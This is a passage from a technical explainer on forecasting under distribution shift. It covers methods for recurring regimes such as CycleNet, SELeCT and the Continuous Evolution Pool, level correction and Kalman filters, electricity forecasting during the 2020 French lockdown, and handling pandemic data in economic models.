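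Retraining on the full history keeps old regimes in the training data but dilutes the new one. DSOF instead draws its batches only from a store of the newest complete pairs. Lau and colleagues found that accuracy improved quickly as the store grew to 300 pairs and only marginally after that, and that a very large store could make forecasts worse by including outdated data. With hourly observations, 300 consecutive pairs start within 12.5 days of one another, so by July a store of that size contains nothing from the winter.

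## Keeping and recalling what was learned about recurring regimes

A forecaster trained only on recent data has to relearn winter patterns every year. To avoid this, it has to keep something from earlier winters, such as an average, a trained model or the data themselves. The best choice depends largely on whether the regime returns on a date known in advance.

### Cycles of known length

For a periodic shift, calendar inputs are often enough. An engineer can add one input for each day of the week, equal to 1 on that day and 0 on the others, so that the model learns a separate average for each day. But each average is then estimated from fewer examples. With 20 weeks of the demand series, estimation error adds 25/20 = 1.25 to the expected squared error of a Friday average, but only 0.25 to that of an average over all 100 weekdays.

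Seasonal differencing removes the cycle from the data instead. It replaces each observation with its change since the same point in the previous cycle:

z_t = x_t − x_{t−W}

Here W is the length of the cycle. The model forecasts z and then adds the old observation back. In the demand series W = 7, and a model that forecasts no change repeats the value from a week earlier. It adjusts to the permanent fall within a week, but a temporary shift causes errors twice. If a one-week strike cuts weekday demand by 20, the weekday forecasts will be 20 too high during the strike and 20 too low the week after.

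*CycleNet* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) stores a learned cycle inside the model. For a weekly cycle in hourly data, it has 168 numbers per series, one for each hour of the week. They start at zero, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. To make a forecast, CycleNet subtracts the stored cycle from the look-back window, forecasts what remains with a linear layer or a small neural network, and adds back the cycle's values for the steps being forecast.

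On electricity data, with L and H both at 96 hours, the stored cycle lowered a linear model's MSE from 0.197 to 0.141. It also lowered the MSE of two larger models, PatchTST (from 0.168 to 0.136) and iTransformer (from 0.148 to 0.136).

Much of this gain probably comes from the short look-back window. A window of 96 hours covers four days, so it never includes the same day of the previous week. It does include several daily cycles, and a stored cycle of only 24 hours barely helped, lowering the linear model's MSE to 0.195. Averaged over four horizons, the weekly cycle cut the linear model's MSE by 21 per cent with a 96-hour window but by only 6 per cent with a two-week window. (The test with the longer window also left out the rescaling of each window, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

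A stored cycle is an average over the past, so outliers can distort it. On road traffic data, a stored cycle lowered iTransformer's MAE by about 2 per cent but raised its MSE by about 5 per cent, which Lin and colleagues attribute mainly to extreme values in the data. The cycle must also have a fixed length, so it can't represent a flu season that starts early one year and late the next. Yearly cycles are difficult to learn because three years of hourly data contain only three examples of each hour of the year, compared with about 156 of each hour of the week. Lin and colleagues think a yearly cycle might need decades of data.

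### Recognising a regime that returns

If a regime returns at irregular times, the forecaster has to recognise it from the data. Widmer and Kubat built an early program for this, FLORA3, which classifies examples using logical rules. It keeps a rule set that fits a window of recent examples, and it stores the rule sets from earlier regimes. A sharp drop in accuracy or a sudden increase in the number of rules suggests the regime has changed. FLORA3 then tests the stored sets on recent examples and either brings back the best one or starts a new one. Its predecessor, FLORA2, didn't store old rule sets, so it relearned every returning regime from scratch.

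A program that stores past regimes needs a way to tell whether recent data match one of them. A single measure is often not enough, because two models that behave very differently can have the same error rate on a given window. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes each regime with a "fingerprint" of at least 65 measures, which summarise the inputs, the true and predicted labels, the errors and the gaps between errors. The method, FiCSUM, learns which measures best separate the regimes in a particular stream and gives those more weight. It classified more accurately than methods that used only the inputs or only the labels.

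FLORA3 and many later systems check their stored models only after an alarm. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, point out that a stored model can become the best choice while the current one still performs too well to trigger an alarm. In the demand series, a CUSUM with a slack of 10 could miss a permanent fall of 8 for more than a year, and meanwhile the system would not try a stored model that fits the new level.

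Their own method, SELeCT, scores every stored model at each step:

score ∝ (likelihood of the recent data under that model) × (prior probability of that regime coming next)

The prior comes from earlier transitions between regimes. Suppose the noise in the demand series had a standard deviation of 20, and a weekday were followed by a reading of 78. On the data alone, the weekend regime is about 1.2 times as likely as the weekday regime, because 78 is slightly closer to 60 than to 100. But four out of five weekdays are followed by another weekday, so the weekday regime is more than three times as likely overall. SELeCT then switches models only if another model has scored better by more than chance would explain, which stops it from switching back and forth in noisy data.

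SELeCT matched its stored models to the true regimes with precision and recall above 0.9. This means that a model's matching regime was active for over 90 per cent of the time the model was in use, and the model was in use for over 90 per cent of the time that regime was active. These were classification tasks in which the right answer arrived immediately, whereas in forecasting a score based on complete horizons would lag by H steps.

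*Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SOLID, a method that keeps past data instead of past models. Before each forecast, SOLID finds earlier samples from a similar context, such as the same phase of a cycle, and briefly trains the model's last layer on them. It trains only that layer because training the whole network on a handful of samples could easily distort it.

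A companion test checks whether a model needs this help by calculating the mutual information between the model's residuals and their context. This is zero if the residuals have the same distribution in every context. For example, if a model always forecasts the average of the demand series before the fall, about 88.6, its residuals average zero overall. But they average +11.4 on weekdays and −28.6 on weekends, so the mutual information is high.

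Across seven forecasters and eight datasets, SOLID reduced error by an average of 8.7 to 15.1 per cent where the test showed a strong dependence on context, and by 0.3 to 6.3 per cent elsewhere. It added about 20 per cent to the computing time. SOLID needs access to past data, which privacy rules may forbid, and it has no similar samples to retrieve in a novel regime.

### The Continuous Evolution Pool

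The Continuous Evolution Pool (CEP), by Zhan and colleagues, is a model pool that stores no raw data. For each forecaster it keeps a signature made up of a mean and a standard deviation, which blends recent windows with a longer history. CEP works as follows:

1. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the present look-back window.
2. It finds the forecaster with the nearest signature, using ordinary straight-line distance.
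3. If the window's mean is more than three of the signature's standard deviations from the signature's mean, CEP copies that forecaster and assigns the copy to the new regime. A new forecaster has a grace period of 15 samples before it can be split in this way.
4. The chosen forecaster makes the forecast. When the outcomes arrive, CEP updates only that forecaster, and it skips the update if the outcomes themselves look like a different regime.
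5. It deletes any forecaster that has been idle for more than 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made.

Because steps 1 to 3 use only the inputs, CEP can switch forecasters without waiting for outcomes. A copied forecaster starts with what its parent learned, which should help if the regimes have something in common.

Zhan and colleagues tested CEP with seven kinds of forecaster on eight series, using a look-back window of 60 steps and averaging the results for horizons of 30 and 60. CEP lowered the MSE in 47 of the 56 pairings, and the average reduction over all 56 was 3.5 per cent. Of the other nine pairings, seven were on road traffic, where the MSE did not change, and two were on weather data, where it rose slightly. Some of the 47 improvements were tiny. For example, TimeMixer's MSE on weather fell from 0.356 to 0.355, which is less than the variation between runs.

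The largest gain was 24 per cent, for a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on exchange rates. Even with that gain, the TCN's MSE was 0.412, higher than the 0.295 that the forecaster SegRNN achieved without a pool. In one-step forecasts the pool made little difference, and the TCN's scores were identical with and without it on all eight series. Zhan and colleagues conclude that short-term forecasts under gradual drift don't need such techniques.

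They also compared CEP with Chronos 2, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, three large forecasters pretrained on many other series, which they applied without any fitting. The table gives the lowest MSE in each group.

| Series | Seven forecasters, no pool | The same seven with CEP | Three pretrained forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.275 | 0.256 | 0.355 |
| ETTh1 (transformer, hourly) | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.308 |
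| ETTh2 (transformer, hourly) | 2.566 | 2.458 | 2.237 |
| ETTm1 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| ETTm2 (transformer, 15 minutes) | 0.232 | 0.227 | 0.350 |
| Exchange rates | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Road traffic | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.597 |
| Weather | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.373 |

The best CEP version beat the pretrained forecasters on seven of the eight series, but the best forecaster without a pool also beat them on those seven. The comparison is therefore better evidence for training on local data than for keeping a pool. It also uses the best of seven local forecasters, chosen after the results were known. CEP's clearest advantage is its size, since its smallest version takes up 0.33 megabytes, compared with 456 for Chronos 2.

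It is unclear whether the gains come from remembering old regimes. A single TCN takes up about 9.8 megabytes, so the reported sizes imply that the TCN pools held between one and three forecasters, and only one on electricity, when the researchers measured them, presumably at the end of each run. In a separate test on electricity, the TCN's MSE was 0.347 without a pool, 0.335 with a pool that never deleted forecasters and 0.314 with the full method. Most of the improvement on that series depended on deleting forecasters, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from keeping them.

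Zhan and colleagues consider the lack of change on road traffic appropriate, because that series has only small, frequent fluctuations and no distinct regimes. But they also tested softmax gating, which blends several forecasters and updates them all. Averaged over the seven kinds of forecaster, its MSE on road traffic was 0.557, against 0.606 for CEP, so using several forecasters could have helped there. On five of the other series, choosing only the nearest forecaster gave lower errors than blending.

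### What the signature misses

CEP's rule for adding a forecaster uses only the mean, so it is insensitive when a series has a strong cycle. Suppose CEP ran on the demand series with a window of 60 days. Every window would contain at least eight weekends, so its mean would hardly differ between Friday and Sunday, and weekends would never get their own forecaster. The mix of weekdays and weekends would also give each window a standard deviation of nearly 19. With CEP's default settings, the window's mean would then have to move by about 45 before CEP added a forecaster, but the permanent fall lowers it by only 14.3. Something similar may have happened on road traffic, which has strong daily and weekly cycles.

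A series can also return to an old level without returning to an old regime. A series that repeats 90, 90, 110, 110 has the same mean and standard deviation as one that repeats 90, 110, 90, 110, but the next value after a 90 is often different. CEP would use the same forecaster for both. Likewise, a mild winter and a lockdown in a cold winter might produce the same average demand but very different peaks during the day. Exchange rates often return to old levels too, but that alone is weak evidence that they will move as they did before. FiCSUM uses many measures to try to avoid such confusions. Zhan and colleagues chose the mean and standard deviation because CEP can update them without keeping old data, and they suggest richer signatures as future work.

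The mathematical argument for CEP has a gap in the same place. Zhan and colleagues bound its regret, which is its total loss minus that of an oracle that always uses the best forecaster for the current regime. With K regimes and T steps, the bound has three parts:

regret ≤ ε · T · M + c · √(K · T) + K · W · M

Here ε is the probability of choosing the wrong forecaster at a given step, M is the largest possible loss in one step, c is a constant, and W is now the number of steps needed to set up a new forecaster. Zhan and colleagues then drop the ε term, arguing that mistakes are very rare when signatures are far apart, and conclude that regret grows only with the square root of T.

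This conclusion doesn't follow, because the ε term grows in proportion to T however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, K = 4 and c = M = 1, the ε term is 100 and the square-root term is 200 after 10,000 steps. After a million steps, they are 10,000 and 2,000. CEP may still do better than a single forecaster that forgets, but the bound does not show that CEP's regret grows more slowly than T. The last term is also too small if CEP repeatedly deletes and relearns a regime, because each relearning adds the set-up regret again.

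### Why memory pays

The theory of combining forecasters, which the field calls experts, offers a firmer argument for memory. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) analyzes a program that forecasts with a weighted combination of n experts. It compares the program's total loss with that of the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight, which switches k times but uses only m different experts. The program's extra loss depends on how much information it takes to describe that sequence. Specifying one expert out of n takes ln n nats (natural-log units of information).

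Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 100 switches. Without memory, each switch means choosing from all 1,000 again, which costs 100 · ln 1,000, or about 691. (Counting the expert in use before the first switch makes it 698.) If the sequence uses only three experts, it is enough to name those three once and then choose among them at each switch:

3 · ln 1,000 + 100 · ln 3 ≈ 21 + 110 = 131

An exact count is lower still, at about 89, because each switch must go to one of the two other experts and the order in which the three are named does not matter. Both approaches also have to account for when the switches happen.

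One way to get close to this saving is to run a separate program for every possible set of three experts, but there are about 166 million such sets. Bousquet and Warmuth found a much cheaper way. After each outcome, the program multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks with the expert's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then mixes in a small share, α, of its past weights:

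new weights = (1 − α) · current weights + α · average of all past weights

An earlier method mixed in equal weights for all the experts instead of their past weights. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth) compares this to a weak restart. With 1,000 experts and a mixed-in share of α = 0.01, the earlier method gives an expert that has been useless for a while a weight of about 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. If the program mixes in past weights, an expert that dominated for a third of the past keeps about 0.01/3, or 0.0033. When its regime returns, it starts with over 300 times as much weight as under the earlier method, so it recovers much sooner.

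This shortcut has a price, because its guarantee pays for the timing of the switches twice. For the version with the best guarantee, which gives recent weights a larger share, the extra loss is at most

m · ln n + k · ln((T − 1)(m − 1)/k) + k · ln ln(eT) + (the usual cost of timing)

With the figures above and T = 2,000, the terms before the usual timing term total about 605 for the method with memory and 698 for the method without it. The advantage disappears at about 4,600 steps, when switches come roughly 46 steps apart. Over a year of hourly data, the method with memory has the worse guarantee, at about 768. These guarantees are for the worst case, so the method can do better in practice.

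In artificial tests with 20,000 experts, Bousquet and Warmuth found that memory sped up recovery when an old expert became the best again. In one test, ten experts took turns for 200 steps each, in a sequence that ran three times. Memory made the results slightly worse in the first round, when every shift was novel, and clearly better in the next two. In another test, stretches of 200 steps for one expert alternated with stretches of 50 for a second. The memoryless method couldn't switch to the second expert within 50 steps. With memory, the second expert's weight rose a little each time, and after five short stretches the method could switch to it in time.

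The theory treats the experts as black boxes, but a stored forecaster can go on learning. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, ask whether such an expert should learn from all the data or only from the periods when it is in use. CEP trains each forecaster only when it is in use, which protects it from the effects of other regimes but also makes it miss changes that affect every regime. If demand grows by 10 per cent over the summer, the winter forecaster will not account for that growth in December.

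### Where memory fails

Recalling the wrong model can be worse than having no memory. In the demand series before the fall, using the weekend average on a weekday, or the reverse, gives an error of 40 and a squared error of 1,600. Always forecasting the overall average of 88.6 gives an average squared error of about 327. Ignoring noise, recall is therefore better only if it picks the wrong regime on fewer than about a fifth of days. If the regimes averaged 100 and 90, mistakes would produce smaller errors but would be more common, because the regimes would be harder to tell apart.

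Regimes can also return in an altered form. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (Anderson, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes a classification system designed for this. After an alarm, the system copies the stored model that best fits the latest data and trains the copy, so that the original is preserved if the match was wrong. It also trains a new model alongside the copy, uses whichever has been more accurate, and keeps the better one at the next alarm. On artificial streams with recurring regimes, it was significantly more accurate than Adaptive Random Forest, a strong method that adapts by replacing its decision trees. On real datasets, accuracy did not differ significantly, but the system ran about six times as fast. Real regimes may return less exactly or less often than artificial ones.

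Sripirakas and Pears (2018), in *Mining Recurrent Concepts in Data Streams using the Discrete Fourier Transform*, store compressed versions of old decision trees. The compression discards fine detail, so a slightly altered regime is more likely to match a stored tree. They tested this on artificial streams in which four regimes kept returning in similar but not identical form. On one of these streams, the compressed trees had lower error than a rival recall method in 90 of 96 returns. But for at least one return in the tests, neither method recognised the regime, and each had to use a new model.

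Finally, a system may delete a model before its regime returns. CEP's default rule removes a forecaster once it has been idle for more than 1.5 times as long as it was in use, assuming that the program counts both in the same units. If a regime fills less than 40 per cent of its cycle, CEP will therefore delete its forecaster before the regime first returns. For example, a winter forecaster used for 90 days, until the end of February, will be deleted in mid-July. Keeping it until December would require a threshold of just over 3, and Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for annual patterns. For a regime that lasts one day a year, such as Christmas, the threshold would have to be 364.

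Other systems have similar rules. Anderson and colleagues' system favours models used recently or often, while Sripirakas and Pears delete the model with the lowest product of accuracy and number of times chosen. All these rules tend to remove rare regimes first, even though a forecast for a rare cold spell may matter more to a grid operator than one for an ordinary weekend. Zhan and colleagues suggest moving unused forecasters to disk instead of erasing them, which would take little space for models of a few megabytes. The system would still have to keep their signatures in the pool to recognise the cold spell when it returned.

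## Forecasting in a regime never seen before

A model pool contains no forecaster for a regime that has never occurred. Other methods that use only the series' past can't be relied on either until the first observation from that regime arrives. Suppose two towns have identical demand up to Sunday night. On Monday a factory closes in one town and demand drops from 100 to 80, while a factory opens in the other and demand rises to 120. A forecaster that uses only past demand has to give both towns the same forecast, which will be wrong by at least 20 in at least one of them. A larger model or a longer history would not help, because the two histories are the same.

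Forecasts in a new regime can improve only by using information from outside the series or data from the regime itself. Methods differ mainly in how much data from the new regime they need.

### Outside information and judgement

Forecasters can sometimes learn the effect of a new event from the people involved. If the factory's managers announce the closure and say that the plant uses 20 units each weekday, an engineer can subtract 20 from Monday's forecast in advance. In the earlier model with an input c for the closure, the engineer would set the coefficient d to −20 by hand, since the historical data could not determine it.

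Forecasters often know that a shift is coming but not how large it will be. *A Cross-Domain Approach to Analyzing the Short-Run Impact of COVID-19* (2020) related falls in US electricity load to case counts and to phone-location data on people staying at home, working on site and visiting shops. Such data can show how far behaviour has changed, but a model still needs data from some days of lockdown to learn how many megawatts load falls as a result.

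Forecasters can also guess which known regime the new one will resemble. A lockdown closes offices and keeps people at home, so weekday electricity use might resemble a Saturday's. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested this guess by running an ordinary forecasting model as though every day were a Saturday. In the first month, the average error was 6.1 per cent of the load, compared with 4.8 per cent when the model was run normally. The Saturday adjustment moved the forecasts in the right direction but by too much, and it helped only when combined with other forecasts.

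### Correcting the level

After one day in the new regime, the forecaster has one residual, and the simplest way to use it is to add it to the next forecast. Economists call this intercept correction because it changes the model's intercept, or constant term. *Seeing into the Future* describes it as adding a recent forecast error to put the forecast "back on track".

In the demand series, the frozen forecast is 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends. The corrected forecast is

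today's frozen forecast + (yesterday's demand − yesterday's frozen forecast)

The table follows it through a week after weekday demand has fallen to 80, ignoring noise.

| Day | Frozen forecast | Yesterday's residual | Corrected forecast | Demand | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Tuesday to Friday | 100 | −20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Saturday | 60 | −20 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
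| Sunday | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The correction lowers the average error from 14.3 to 5.7 a day (40/7). In normal weeks the error stays at 0. The corrected forecast therefore matches the frozen averages in normal weeks and the "repeat yesterday" method after the fall.

The remaining errors come on Saturday and Monday because the frozen forecast is now 20 too high on weekdays but still right at weekends. The correction should stop on Saturday and resume on Monday, but it does both a day late. If demand had fallen by 20 every day, only the first day's forecast would be wrong. Using the residual from the last day of the same kind (weekday or weekend), so that Monday's forecast uses Friday's residual, would remove both errors after the first Monday.

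The operator has to compute the residual from the frozen forecast. If the operator used the corrected forecast's error instead, a correct forecast on Tuesday would give a residual of 0, the correction would drop to 0, and Wednesday's forecast would be 20 too high again.

The correction adds noise because yesterday's residual includes yesterday's noise. This doubles the variance of the noise in the forecast error from 25 to 50. On a day when the correction has the right size, it therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the shift is larger than 5, the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the last five residuals would lower the variance to 30, but the correction would then need five days to take full effect.

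As with seasonal differencing, a brief event causes errors twice, once when it begins and again just after it ends. The correction can also fail at longer horizons. An operator who forecasts the whole week on Sunday night would apply Sunday's residual of 0 to every day, which would leave the forecasts unchanged.

### Forecasting changes instead of levels

The corrected forecast equals yesterday's demand plus the usual change from yesterday to today. In the demand series, level correction is therefore the same as day-to-day differencing, where a model learns changes, such as the drop of 40 from Friday to Saturday, and ignores the level.

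Differencing also helps when a model uses past values as inputs. In the series where each value is 10 plus half the previous one, subtracting one day's equation from the next removes the 10 and leaves

next change = half of the latest change

When the constant rises from 10 to 15, the series moves from 20 to 25. The differenced rule then correctly forecasts 25 + 2.5 = 27.5 without an estimate of the new constant. Once the series settles at 30, the differenced rule forecasts 30 at every horizon, while the undifferenced rule keeps forecasting a fall towards 20. If the noise has a variance of 1, the one-step MSE is then 2 with differencing and 26 without it.

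*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) argues that some models protect forecasts against unforeseen breaks better than others. In its simulations, models of differences forecast better than models of levels after certain kinds of break, and intercept corrections helped narrow the gap. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) derives the biases and error variances of a newer class of robust methods under several problems, including level shifts, one-off impulses and measurement errors. Measurement errors are awkward for differencing because a single reading is not enough to distinguish an error from a real change in level. If a faulty meter once reads 20 too high, the next forecast will also be 20 too high.

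### Models that raise their own learning rate

A state-space model lets its coefficients change over time. In the version that Obst and colleagues used,

demand = θ_t · f(x_t) + noise

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a random step

Here f(x_t) is a list of features, such as the effects of temperature and the day of the week, and θ_t is the list of their current coefficients. The Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960, updates the estimate of θ after each observation. When the only coefficient is the level itself, it moves the estimate by a fraction K of the latest residual:

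K = P / (P + r)

P is the variance of the error in the estimated level, and r is the variance of the noise. K works like a learning rate that rises when the level is uncertain and falls as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a filter tracks the weekday level of the demand series, with r = 25 and random steps of variance 0.25. K settles at about 0.095, so after the fall of 20 the filter needs seven weekdays to halve its error. If the operator knows on Monday that a break has happened and adds 400 to P, K jumps to 0.94 and the forecast for Tuesday is about 81. K then drops to 0.49 on Tuesday and 0.33 on Wednesday, so the filter roughly averages the weekdays since the break. It adapts almost as fast as a full level correction would, without permanently doubling the noise.

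The operator still has to recognise the break. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) uses a method called VIKING, which estimates the variances of the noise and of the random steps from the data and lets both drift. One large residual might only mean a noisy day, but a moving level better explains several in the same direction, so the learning rate rises. VIKING still needs a setting for how fast the variances can change.

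### French electricity in the first lockdown

EDF, France's main electricity supplier, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds together smooth curves for inputs such as temperature and the time of year. The forecasts are normally off by about 1 per cent, but in the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown the error rose to about 5 per cent, and specialists had to correct them by hand. The GAM that Obst and colleagues tested kept overestimating demand, even though its inputs included demand from the previous day and the previous week.

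They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019, then compared several ways of adapting it. Some used a Kalman filter to rescale the fitted curves, adjusting about ten coefficients instead of refitting every curve. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole model by taking a limited number of gradient steps from the old coefficients. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of demand. A dash means the method did not apply before the lockdown.

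| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (recent demand only) | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM, not adapted | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM, with ARIMA correcting its residuals | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, break at the lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM, fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
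| GAM, with changes learned from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| GAM, Italian changes, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| GAM, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted blend of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own recent values, lost less accuracy than the GAM when the lockdown began but was still less accurate. Robustness to a shift is therefore not enough if a method ignores the weather. Correcting the GAM's residuals with ARIMA helped only a little, perhaps because the strength of the correction was estimated from calm years, when large, lasting residuals were rare. Adding a break to the Kalman filter helped much more.

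Fine-tuning mainly changed the coefficients on recent demand. The coefficient linking Monday's demand to Sunday's fell sharply, and the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose. The old model had learned that demand climbs on Mondays and drops on Saturdays, but in lockdown the days had become much more alike. Level correction also goes wrong on Mondays and Saturdays in the demand series, because the weekly pattern changed along with the level.

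Italy's national lockdown began a week before France's, so lockdown data were available there first. Obst and colleagues built a similar GAM for Italy and fine-tuned it on Italian data up to 15 March. They then scaled the changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted French model had an RMSE of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadapted GAM and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break.

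The benefit did not last, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption in the second month. The Italian changes became misleading, and the error rose to 6.09 per cent. Fine-tuning on French data solved this, but by then the Italian data added little. Data from other places can also make forecasts worse from the start. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) found that training on data from several areas of Alberta together made one class of models worse during drift, probably by diluting local patterns.

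A blend that gave more weight to methods with smaller recent errors did best in the first month, with an error of 2.54 per cent. Without the Saturday forecaster, its error was 3.01 per cent. That forecaster was poor by itself, but it forecast too little while the others forecast too much, so the errors partly cancelled. Obst and colleagues included it after seeing that lockdown days resembled Saturdays, and they used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so an operator working live in March 2020 would probably have done somewhat worse.

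### A live test ten months later

De Vilmarest and Goude won a competition that tested forecasts in real time from 18 January to 16 February 2021. Entrants forecast hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 gigawatts. The table gives the MAE, in megawatts, of four kinds of model from their later analysis. "Additive" refers to a GAM.

| How the coefficients change | Autoregression | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
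|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all after 2019 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| One break in March 2020, constant otherwise | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Steady drift, tuned on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Faster steady drift, set using 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| VIKING, which learns the rate of drift | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The filter with a single break had done well over twelve weeks in France, but here it made three of the four models worse than leaving them frozen. It is designed for behaviour that changes once and then stays the same, whereas demand probably kept changing as restrictions came and went. VIKING came close to the best results without anyone choosing a drift rate for the coefficients, but it didn't beat the filter with the faster steady drift. The published VIKING figures also come from a version that the researchers improved after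 the competition.

All these figures include a correction based on the latest residuals, which is a more elaborate form of level correction. This correction reduced the frozen neural network's error by only 3 per cent in early 2020, before the lockdowns, and by 57 per cent in the 2021 test. It helped much more after the shift, as we would expect from the demand example.

Refitting needs the most data from the new regime. De Vilmarest and Goude retrained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, every day on all the data available. Its MAE was 15.0, compared with 11.2 for their adaptive linear model. The random forest had also been less accurate than the linear model before the pandemic, so refitting does not account for the whole gap. But old data still made up most of the forest's training set, and the ten months of new data did not cover a full year.

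The winning entry had an MAE of 10.84, about 1 per cent of the average load. It combined many forecasts, and the team kept changing the combination by hand. On 8 February, for example, they used only the forecaster that had done best in the previous week. If they had kept their first combination throughout, the MAE would have been 10.51. The difference is small over one month, but it suggests that a few days' errors are a poor guide to which method to trust.

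### What to do with the data afterwards

After a novel episode ends, its data stay in the history and can distort later forecasts. Suppose a strike cuts weekday demand from 100 to 80 for ten days and demand then returns to 100. The average of those days and 100 ordinary weekdays is 98.2, so dropping the strike days gives a better forecast. If the fall had been permanent, dropping them would leave the forecast 20 too high. During the strike, forecasters may not know which case applies. If there is a 30 per cent chance that demand stays at 80 tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance that it returns to 100, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 94.

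Economists faced this problem on a larger scale in 2020. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) studied vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several variables from their joint past values. When they treated the pandemic months like any others, the economy's estimated response to a rise in unemployment became explosive.

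Their remedy multiplies the model's usual noise by a factor s_t, which equals 1 before March 2020. The estimates of s_t are around 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. To estimate the coefficients, they divide each month's equation by its s_t, which divides the weight of its squared error by s_t². April 2020 therefore counts about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. These low weights explain why dropping the three months gave nearly the same coefficients.

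Dropping the pandemic data, however, gave much narrower ranges for future values, because this amounted to assuming that the economy would be as calm as it was before the pandemic. Lenza and Primiceri let the extra noise fade by about 20 per cent a month after May, so that s, starting from 20, would still be about 5 in December. They had to assume this rate because their data ended in May. In their 2020 paper they concluded that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

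Other economists were more willing to discard the data. According to Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors*, Schorfheide and Song found that forecasts made after the extreme months were about as good as those made before the pandemic, and they suggested excluding March to June 2020. Cascaldi-Garcia's own method gives each extreme month a separate indicator, an input that equals 1 in that month and 0 otherwise. If the indicators' coefficients can take any value, they account for everything unusual about those months, which is equivalent to dropping those months from the data. Restricting the size of the coefficients keeps some of the information. In Cascaldi-Garcia's empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the pandemic signal.

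*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) instead considers adding a single COVID variable to the model or removing its estimated effect from the data. A single indicator for the whole episode is also useful in demand forecasting. In the strike example, it keeps the ordinary weekday average at 100 and separately estimates that a strike lowers demand by 20. If workers strike again, the shift will be a recurring one, and the forecaster can use that estimate from the first day.

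Unusual data can also distort later forecasts when models use them as inputs. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that their model had overestimated demand on 5 February in each of the last three years, perhaps because of a local holiday. They lowered that day's forecast by up to about 4 per cent. A week later they adjusted the recorded demand for 5 February, because their models used the previous week's demand as an input and would otherwise have repeated the dip on 12 February.

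### Data centres on the power grid

The growth of data centres is a current example of a novel shift, though it is slower than a lockdown. ESIG's *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025) reports that US electricity demand was fairly flat for two decades, but that utilities now forecast peak demand to rise by about 166 gigawatts, or 20 per cent, by 2030. Data centres account for roughly 55 per cent of the expected growth. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, expects demand for winter 2026–27 to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed.

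PJM, the largest US grid operator, has compared its forecast of large new loads for summer 2025 with the actual loads. In the four zones with usable records, the July peak of these loads was about 8,170 megawatts, some 8 per cent above the forecast (PJM, 2026). In the Dominion zone in Virginia, where most of this load is, the peak was 5,563 megawatts against a forecast of 4,970. The forecast was slightly too high for one of the other zones and 13 per cent too high for another.

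Forecasts for later years may instead be too high. PJM cut its forecast of the summer 2027 peak from about 164 to 160 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* cites an estimate that utilities may be overstating data-centre growth by 25 gigawatts by 2030. Developers ask to connect far more capacity than they eventually build, so simply adding up their requests overstates future demand.

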